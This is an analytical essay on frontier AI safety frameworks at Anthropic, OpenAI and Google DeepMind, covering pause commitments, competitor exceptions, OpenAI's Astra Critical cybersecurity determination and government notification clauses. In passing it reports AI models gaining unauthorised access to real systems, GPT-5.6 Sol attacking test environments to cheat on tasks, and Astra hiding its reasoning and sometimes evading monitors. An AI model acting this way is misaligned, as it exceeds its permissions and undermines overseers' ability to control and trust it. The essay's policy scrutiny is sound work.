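Anthropic's rules on temporary gaps in safeguards are looser than under version 2.2, which called for an equally strong substitute when an ASL-3 safeguard was missing. Anthropic must now either keep to the protections it has described in a Risk Report or record and report noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. It should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this does not apply to temporary ones. If Anthropic published a report on 1 March and later that month had to switch off a filter for two weeks, the public might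 not learn of it until 1 September.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations that depend on its competitors. One applies when it is clearly in the lead on automated research. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If the necessary security took nine months to build and a rival caught up after four, the commitment would delay Anthropic's work by four months, and the company could then go ahead without the security.

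When all of its competitors have strong protections, Anthropic must delay until its own protections match theirs. This delay does not end when Anthropic loses a lead, so it could last longer than one that does.

In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic added the statement that it may also pause in other cases. The company described that version's changes as mostly clarifications. The statement has some practical value, because an employee proposing a pause can cite it to a colleague who thinks the policy allows delay only in the two competitor scenarios. But executives could consider a pause and reject it without breaching the policy.

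### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, the model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The company's framework also lists specific requirements, some of which apply earlier.

| Ability at the High level | Security controls | Protection against misuse before release | Protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
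|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required | Required |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI can therefore keep developing a model rated High in biology while its misuse filters are unfinished, as long as the model is secure. Cybersecurity has the extra requirement because a model skilled at hacking might get past the restrictions and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control its models.

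At the Critical level, the model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework states this requirement in two ways that could lead to different results. For each kind of ability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has *specified* safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, which means they have to work.

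Suppose OpenAI takes two weeks to write the standard and three months to build the protections. Development could resume after two weeks under the halt clause alone, but under the general requirement OpenAI would have to wait until the protections were good enough. The stricter reading fits the framework better because the general requirement appears in it several times. It also fits OpenAI's announcement that its Astra model had reached Critical and needed "stronger safeguards during development and before release".

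The halt could still come late for AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in this category if it is a superhuman research agent, or if OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At four weeks per generation, which is OpenAI's example, the company could build about three new generations in three months before the second test was met. The framework calls this test a "lagging indicator", so an early halt would depend on recognising the superhuman agent.

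The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that safeguards work, and that it had not yet decided how to respond to Critical models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, two weeks before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, Axios reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

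The framework is also less demanding when safeguards fail after a launch. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It does not promise to restrict or withdraw the model during the review, although leadership can choose to do so.

### Exceptions when a competitor goes first

Most promises to wait have an exception for careless competitors. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception. By version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or would do so imminently, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed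 a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

OpenAI's exception requires firmer evidence than a forecast, because the other developer must already have built or released its system. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and share information to show that its own safeguards are still more protective. But the framework does not set a deadline for the acknowledgement or require it before the change takes effect.

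Of OpenAI's conditions for weakening its safeguards, the one that matters most is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met this condition. Suppose a rival's filter stops half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stops 95%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival's model were equally capable and open to everyone, the change might not meaningfully increase the overall risk, because attackers could already use that model. If the rival's model were weaker or hard to obtain, OpenAI's weaker filter would give attackers help they could not already get.

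Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without a formal adjustment. When the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses whether any launch has sufficient safeguards, it considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. The framework does not require a separate public acknowledgement when that risk affects the group's advice.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar measures. For future, more demanding safeguards, it now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, because the safeguards would have stayed in place under the old rule but are optional under the new one.

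### Which rules require a stop

Google DeepMind requires a stop before high-risk internal use of some models, but only a review when a model reaches an alert threshold.

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, required the company to stop developing a model that reached the critical risk level if the company could not reduce the risk. At the next level down, high, Meta could continue development but would not release the model until it had reduced the risk. A model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so applying the threshold meant comparing the model with other available tools.

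The rules in force at the three main developers differ as follows.

| Situation | Operative words or rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: one of the two competitor scenarios applies | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Stop, while the scenario applies |
| Anthropic: other cases | "would strongly consider pausing" | No required stop |
| OpenAI: High | Safeguards must be sufficient before release | Stop on release |
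| OpenAI: Critical | "halt further development" | Stop on development |
| OpenAI: safeguards fail after release | "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" | Review |
| Google DeepMind: high-risk internal use | The responsible body must first accept the remaining risk | Stop on that use until approval |
| Google DeepMind: alert threshold | Assess the model and plan a response | Review |

### The argument against pausing alone

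Anthropic's main reason for dropping its general pause commitment is a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless others show it too. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

The risk to society depends on all leading developers together, but a pause by one company still removes that company's share of the risk. That share could be large if the company has the most capable model, which may pose dangers that no other model does yet. Anthropic partly accepts this point by promising to delay when it has a clear lead.

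The next premise is that competitors would carry on during a pause. Karnofsky argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint if they could trust each other. Anthropic has taken a similar position. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, quotes the company as saying that a useful pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries".

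Leading American companies have since shown more willingness to slow down together than Karnofsky described in February. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports combining collective action among developers with government intervention. These statements support Anthropic's view that companies need outside help to slow down, but they don't bind developers in other countries.

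Anthropic argues that a company that pauses will fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, leaving the least careful developers to set the pace. How much it loses depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped for years, as Karnofsky feared Anthropic might have to, would probably lose customers, staff and influence.

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that a company can briefly pause some training without losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic then paused some of its training, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the restricted environments in which its models work. OpenAI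 had paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and still released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra its most capable broadly deployed model. These were not perfect tests of acting alone, because neither company stopped all its work and Fortune reported that some in the industry attributed the pauses to the open letter.

#### Whether a pause would persuade anyone

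Even a costly pause could be worthwhile if it convinced governments and competitors that the danger was real. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal, because a company does not give up revenue lightly, and that it could have prompted action on the collective problem.

Karnofsky expects the opposite in the present political climate. He thinks Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that the leader in a race is best placed to propose a draw, so a company that has fallen behind has less influence over the others. The Irish Times (2026) reported in June Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would mainly shift leadership to others and do little to encourage wider discussion.

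A simple calculation shows how this disagreement depends on the length of the pause. Let r be the risk that a company removes by waiting for its safeguards, and d the added risk from other developers as the company falls behind. Let s be the chance that its pause leads to an industry-wide slowdown, and B the amount by which that slowdown would reduce the risk. A pause lowers the total risk if

r + s × B > d.

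Suppose, with invented figures, that r is 0.5 percentage points and B is 3 points.

| Added risk from falling behind (d) | Chance of an industry-wide slowdown needed to justify the pause |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points, for a short pause | None |
| 0.8 points | More than 10% |
| 2 points, for a very long pause | More than 50% |

With these figures, a short pause is justified even if nobody else reacts. A very long one is justified only if it is likely to change what others do, and Karnofsky and GovAI's analysts disagree about how likely that is. Karnofsky would also count the harm from a false alarm, which could make later warnings less credible. Counting that harm could mean that a pause needs a higher chance of changing others' behavior to be justified.

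#### From a bad pause to no commitment

A company may still have reason to promise to pause, even though many pauses would be unwise. The old policy already had an exception for when competitors were careless, but Karnofsky doubts that using it would have caused useful public alarm. He thinks other developers would have concluded that they could drop such commitments when inconvenient. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he isn't confident that anyone can define them in advance.

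Williams and Freund largely agree with Anthropic here. They compare three options:

- keep the commitment and actually pause;
- keep it and rely on the exception, which would tempt the company to argue that its models add little risk;
- drop it openly and add other measures.

They prefer the last because they value honesty about a company's limits over promises it will not keep. The temptation they describe partly remains, since Anthropic can still rely on marginal risk, though it needs approval from its board and the LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role.

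They also object to how Anthropic carried out the change. Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so some now have less confidence in its other promises. Competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more about their risks. And if only collective action can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has. The company has since said that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, will study and help build the systems that a coordinated slowdown would need.

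Williams and Freund suggest some commitments that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could also commit to pauses with a fixed maximum length. For example, it could promise to stop the affected training for up to a month whenever a required protection fails, and then either show that the problem is fixed or publish its reasons for continuing. The collective-action argument is strong against a promise to wait indefinitely for security that may take years to build, but much weaker against a limited pause, because a month's delay would rarely let a less careful competitor take the lead.

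## OpenAI's Astra model as a test of the rules

OpenAI applied its rules for the Critical level for the first time in August 2026, after tests of an unreleased model called Astra. In the four weeks between the first unclear result and the public release, OpenAI paused part of its work, announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, restarted its largest training run and then confirmed that the model was Critical.

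### From an unclear result to a release

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. OpenAI also paused any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights.

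In a post on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release.

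OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Much of the evidence came from trials in which Astra attacked widely used, well-defended software while OpenAI's experts supervised without giving hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual defences, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

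Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave less clear results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of the Critical definition, one version of which requires success against "many" hardened systems.

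OpenAI deserves some credit for choosing the higher level. However, the choice was only a small burden on the company by 1 September, because it already considered its safeguards sufficient for release and had restarted the large run four days earlier.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company might also ask ordinary users to review actions that its safety systems had flagged.

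### Two separate reasons for pausing

OpenAI stopped work that summer because of both the Astra finding and the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reported that the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before letting it resume. In the week of the Astra finding, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI was therefore already slowing its research for reasons unrelated to the Critical threshold.

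It is less clear which of the two reasons explains the two-week training pause. OpenAI gave both as background in a post on 18 August. That day it also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). But in a post on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. Neither post gives the dates of the pause.

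The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence that the Critical rule can stop training. The Astra finding more clearly led OpenAI to pause work that did not meet the new controls and to add monitoring of the model.

### Who was told and who approved

The public record identifies the people who made the release decision only in general terms.

| Person or body | Known role | What remains unknown |
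|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Made a recommendation, informed by an internal Safeguards Report | When it met and whether any members disagreed |
| OpenAI's leadership | Determined that the safeguards were sufficient for the launch | Whether the chief executive or a delegate decided |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | None that OpenAI has described in its announcements | Whether it knew about the finding, reviewed the release or approved it |
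| US government | Received notice of the planned delay and reviewed the model | What the review covered |
| Congress | None that OpenAI has described in its announcements | Whether OpenAI briefed any members privately |
| Outside testers | Tested the model before release, with no power to approve it | How far their results changed the safeguards |

The gap in the record matters most for the SSC, the only body on the list that could both act independently of OpenAI's executives and stop the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in May about two formal delays, so neither can be Astra's. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has said the committee will oversee OpenAI's investigation into the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI made no similar statement about Astra in its four announcements from 7 August to 3 September, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee was closely involved.

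A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the government had requested no changes after its review. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that the review was voluntary and that its terms expressly ruled out advance clearance. The government's answer was therefore not an approval in the way a licence would be.

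Members of Congress reacted to the wider series of incidents at AI companies. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes growing efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

### What the framework required at each step

OpenAI followed the April 2025 framework closely at some points and loosely at others.

| Step in 2026 | What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
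|---|---|---|
| 7 August: unclear result | Work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold | Strengthened its safeguards, and also announced the result, which the framework did not require |
| 7 August: partial pause | A halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Continued some Astra training under stricter controls |
| 18 August: planned rewrite | An updated framework, which OpenAI expected to have before any model reached Critical | Announced the update but released Astra without it |
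| 28 August: large run restarts | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Set new requirements first, but gave no assessment of the run's remaining risk in its announcement |
| 3 September: release | A SAG recommendation, a leadership decision and a public account | Did all three, leaving confidential details out of the public account |

The main dispute is over the halt. OpenAI can argue that the halt clause did not yet apply in August because it had not determined that Astra was Critical. By the time it made that determination, it had set out the safeguards it considered necessary. On a literal reading, this may be enough, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards.

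This defence fits poorly with OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. If Astra counted as Critical from 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped all further development until the standard was ready. Instead, it introduced new security controls as a precaution and paused only the work that did not meet them. It was still putting those controls in place on 18 August.

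A partial pause may still have been the better policy. Staff cannot test a model's safeguards without running it, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved workloads to the new systems. But the framework makes no exception for such work, and the announcements do not show how much of the continued training was for safety or alignment.

Not For Private Gain also points out that the halt is missing from the Frontier Governance Framework, the document that OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under California law. If the critics are right, OpenAI could break the most demanding rule in the Astra case without facing such a penalty.

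### Whether OpenAI showed that the safeguards were sufficient

The framework requires that, before release, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It does not specify how much risk may remain, but OpenAI promises in the framework to choose a way to measure each safeguard and a target level of effectiveness.

For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement did not include a pass mark, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% met the company's own standard.

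A simple calculation shows why the figure cannot settle the question alone. Suppose an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a single harmful answer is much less than a successful attack on a bank or power grid. OpenAI also uses separate filters, broader refusals for suspicious accounts and limits on access to the most dangerous functions. Whether the risk is small enough depends on how often an attacker could get past all these safeguards, and the refusal rate measures only one of them.

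The other danger is that Astra itself might attack a system without permission. OpenAI built a test for this based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that not having observed failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

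OpenAI also disclosed evidence against its own case. Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. The UK government's AI Security Institute found abilities that could help Astra avoid monitoring, but did not test whether the model could do so. The institute also had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent.

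There is good published evidence that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in the situations OpenAI tested. It does not show that the remaining risk was low enough, because Astra was also much better at hacking, so a failure could do more damage. The internal Safeguards Report may show that it was, but OpenAI published only a summary, partly to avoid helping attackers. That reason is sensible, but it leaves outsiders relying on the company's judgement for the most important step in the argument.

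### The criticism that OpenAI improvised

Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI with pausing some work but accused it of improvising Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need". The critics argued that OpenAI should have set the standard in advance, as its framework had envisioned. They also thought the framework was not serving its purpose, because OpenAI was revising it only after a serious incident.

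The individual measures had precedents in the 2025 framework, which listed isolated environments, limits on internet access, encryption and AI monitoring among its protections for High models. The framework did not say how strong these protections had to be at the Critical level. The critics are right that OpenAI should have specified this first, because a company that sets its standard weeks before a launch may be tempted to fit it to the safeguards it already has.

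OpenAI partly conceded the point in August when it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. It also said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen and test the protections, and that these were now sufficient. This answers the criticism that OpenAI rushed ahead without safeguards, but doesn't explain why it wrote the standard so late.

Critics also asked about the staff behind the process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

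### The promised rewrite and the September guidelines

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, before the Astra finding, and it was not the promised rewrite. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current protections during research, internal use and public release, but it did not replace the Preparedness Framework.

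OpenAI published the most detailed new rules on 28 September. These guidelines cover the safety documentation it wants developers to prepare before continuing a frontier training run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that those for AI cannot yet be as rigorous.

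The process has several steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site:

- the training team argues that its alignment training, isolation of the model and monitoring are adequate;
- a colleague outside that team writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws and gives an independent view of the risk;
- the training team responds;
- senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

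The reviewers include the head of the research division or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Unlike the SAG, which can only advise, the head of safety could stop a run even if both research leaders wanted to continue. But all three are insiders, and the head of safety may hesitate to overrule more powerful colleagues.

Under the guidelines, internal oversight bodies such as the SSC should also have access to the safety case. But access is weaker than a duty to notify, because a committee may not know that there is a new document to read.

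Some of the rules would apply during training. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, and the company should have a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem undermines the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that senior leaders' performance reviews should cover the safety case and any incident response. It also reports that OpenAI had just announced another pause in training its latest model, after more reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

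OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice in September but expected to keep changing them. If they had applied a month earlier, OpenAI would have needed a written safety case, a dissent report and the agreement of every senior reviewer before restarting its large run on 28 August. The 2025 framework requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model in development, but it has no comparable procedure for approving an individual training run.

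## Voluntary promises to tell governments

OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. Two of its competitors had already stated in their frameworks that they would tell, or aim to tell, a government about certain dangerous models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and listed voluntary promises to notify governments only for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found none for OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and did not cover Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic dropped its promise three months later.

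The table also includes weaker arrangements that resemble a promise to notify, such as one from Z.ai, a Chinese developer that described its emergency procedures in the institute's survey.

| Developer and document | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | A model needs more than the company's second level of protection | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | None | Unspecified | "Will notify" |
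| Anthropic, same versions, footnote | Anthropic does not release a model publicly | The same | None | Evaluation details | "Will likely" share |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A model reaches the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons | "Policymakers" | None | Threats and policy recommendations | "Will" share, as a company plan |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | "Appropriate government authorities" | None | "Relevant information" | "Aim to share" |
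| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model could help with nuclear or radiological threats | "Appropriate US government actors" | None | Unspecified | Consultation on stronger safeguards |
| Z.ai, survey answer | Unspecified | "Relevant government agencies" | A "24-hour communication protocol" | Unspecified | Describes a capability, not a promise |

Z.ai's protocol could mean that officials hear within a day, or only that someone is available around the clock.

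### Anthropic's notice to the US government

Anthropic included the notice in version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024. The notice applied to any model that required stronger protections than AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the company's default standard, which was designed to stop most opportunistic attackers. Version 2.2, in force until February 2026, kept the same wording.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated research could both lead to a notice. Hacking ability had no threshold, because Anthropic was still studying what safeguards such ability might require. A model exceptionally good at breaking into computers would therefore not have required a notice unless Anthropic decided it needed safeguards stronger than ASL-2.

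The precautionary default made this promise stronger than it looks, because Anthropic also had to notify the government about any model it could not clear. Claude Opus 4 was such a model in May 2025.

But the clause did not name an agency, set a deadline or specify what the notice had to contain. Executives had to share a decision to release such a model with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they could tell the government afterwards. Suppose they decided on 1 April that a model needed stronger protections and released it on 1 May. Anthropic could have kept its promise by notifying the government on 2 April, giving officials 29 days to prepare, or on 2 May, after the model was already released.

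The footnote on unreleased models described only what Anthropic expected to do, but it covered the models that outsiders know least about and gave some idea of what officials would receive. Anthropic also planned to give AI safety institutes its confidential list of the specific weapons-related abilities that worried it. With that list, an official could have learned much more from a short notice.

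### How the notice disappeared

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain the notice, and neither do the eight governance commitments in version 3.4. Anthropic publishes redlines marking the changes for several versions of its policy, but its policy page does not list one for version 3.0. The change log describes that version only as a "comprehensive rewrite", so readers can find the removal only by comparing the two texts. Williams and Freund do not mention the removal in their detailed account of what changed.

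Neither the change log nor the policy page explains why Anthropic removed the clause. One possible reason is that the notice had become less informative. By February 2026, Anthropic had been using the next level of protections, ASL-3, for nine months. Read literally, the clause required the same notice for every new model that needed those protections, whether the case was routine or much more dangerous. This would have been a good reason to move the trigger to a higher level, but it does not explain removing the clause altogether.

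Anthropic had also begun to separate its voluntary policy from its legal duties. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and other regulation, and version 3.0 of the voluntary policy leaves regulatory requirements that go beyond it to separate documents. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the compliance framework that the framework covered how the company responds to safety incidents, but did not mention notifying the federal government about models that need stronger protections.

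In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". It was referring to the transparency practices that the law requires, which did not include Anthropic's promise to notify the US government. According to METR, the commitments in a framework published under SB 53 are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic had made its promise only in its voluntary policy, so it could drop the promise without facing those fines.

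The law does require some overlapping reports. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said these included confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally. The reports go to California, whereas the old notice was for the federal government.

Anthropic's version 3.4 contains one promise that partly resembles the old notice. If a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying threats, recommend policies for detecting and responding to them early, and share this work with policymakers. But this threshold is much higher than the trigger for the old notice, which was a model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education. Since May 2026, the threshold has been a model that could stand in for one of a small group of world-leading specialists, who may number in the hundreds. The new promise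 also concerns the threat in general, so Anthropic could keep it without telling policymakers much about the model itself.

### The conditions in Google DeepMind's clause

Google DeepMind's promise to tell governments appeared in version 2.0 of its framework and remained in version 3.0. According to the Future of Life Institute, it applied if the company assessed that a model had reached a critical capability level "that poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Almost every part of that condition excluded some cases.

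| Words in the clause | Cases that they excluded |
|---|---|
| "We assess" | An outside tester finds a danger, but the company disagrees |
| "Has reached a CCL" | The model has reached only an alert threshold, or the tests are inconclusive |
| "Unmitigated" | The model is dangerous, but the company believes its safeguards control the risk |
| "Material risk to overall public safety" | The risk is minor, or affects only a small group |
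| "Aim to share" | The company intends to tell a government but in the end does not |
| "Relevant information" | The company considers a detail irrelevant |
| "Where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI" | The company believes that telling a government would not help |

Because of the second condition, Google DeepMind's clause did not apply to the uncertain result for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. Anthropic's clause did apply to Claude Opus 4, though the company was similarly unsure about that model.

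The word "unmitigated" in Google DeepMind's clause excluded even more cases. Anthropic promised to notify the government whenever a model needed stronger protections, whether or not they were already in place. Google DeepMind aimed to share information only if it judged that its protections had left a material risk. It would therefore have told officials about failures of protection, but not about dangerous abilities it believed it had under control.

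A developer would normally hold back a model it knew had uncontrolled risks. The clause would therefore have mattered most in emergencies, such as when someone stole a model's weights, safeguards failed after a release, or a model in internal use turned out to be more dangerous than staff had thought. Officials would need to act quickly in all these cases, but the company had promised only to "aim" to tell them, with no deadline.

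Some of Google's caution is reasonable, because it operates in many countries and could not sensibly promise to give details of a dangerous model to every government that might want them. The phrase "appropriate government authorities" lets Google exclude governments that might misuse the information and include governments outside the United States, which Anthropic's clause did not cover. But a company can choose carefully which governments to tell and still make a firm promise to tell them.

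### OpenAI and the industry's own exchange

The closest equivalent in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track as closely as biology or hacking. If a model could meaningfully help someone create such a threat, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. The company could not fully assess the danger alone because much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified. This is less of a problem with hacking, and the framework has no similar consultation for a model like Astra.

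For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. Officials can read these like anyone else, but OpenAI may redact or summarise them to protect safety or its intellectual property.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement to share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It covers weaknesses that could undermine a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. If they use it as intended, a company's competitors could learn about a dangerous ability before any government does.

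### Whether government testing makes a notice unnecessary

Governments can also learn about a model by testing it. On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) describes working with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on independent tests. Officials who test a model before release can see its abilities for themselves instead of relying on the company's description of the results, and they may do so before the company has reached a conclusion.

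A notice would still show governments that the company itself believes the model needs stronger protections, which a test might not reveal. Anthropic's outside testers also reach its models through an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses, so they can examine what a model does but learn little about how well Anthropic protects the weights against theft. That protection was one of the main things that changed when a model moved beyond ASL-2.

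Testing also takes longer than reading a one-page notice, which an official can do in minutes. The UK institute could not finish testing Astra as an agent before its release. Anthropic's account describes tests the company has arranged but no duty to submit every model, and a company has less reason to arrange tests for a model it does not plan to release.

Testing is therefore a fairly good substitute for a notice when government experts have had enough time to examine a public model, but a much worse one for an internal model they have never seen. Anthropic's 30-day rule may eventually lead to a public analysis of such a model, but the policy lets the company redact details that could help someone cause harm. Officials may need those details to prevent that harm, and the policy does not require Anthropic to send them an unredacted copy.

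### What a government could do with a notice

A government that received a notice early enough could take several useful steps:

- ask to test the model or examine its safeguards;
- warn the organisations most likely to face attacks;
- help the company protect the weights from foreign spies;
- ask the company to delay the release or limit access;
- find out whether other developers are close to the same ability.

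The notice gives officials no legal power, so the company could refuse a request for testing or delay. Warning possible victims depends less on the company's consent, but the notice must be detailed enough. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in software that hospitals use. With a month's notice, officials could bring in the software's maker and help hospitals install repairs before the model's release. Without notice, attackers and defenders would start work on the same day. A notice stating only that the model "requires stronger protections" would satisfy Anthropic's old clause, but officials would not learn from it which software to repair.

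The value of early notice also depends on the danger. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but new vaccines or better systems for detecting outbreaks take much longer. So for biological risks, notice would be more useful at an early-warning threshold than after the AI developer had confirmed a dangerous ability. Neither Anthropic's old clause nor Google DeepMind's was designed to give notice that early, although Anthropic's precautionary default sometimes had a similar effect.

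#### Secrecy

A company may worry that what it tells officials about a model's dangerous ability will leak. A leaked notice could show criminals which model to target or show competitors what the company had achieved. This risk is a good reason to leave out instructions, prompts and technical methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold the name of the threshold, the state of the safeguards and the planned release date, some of which the company would publish at launch anyway.

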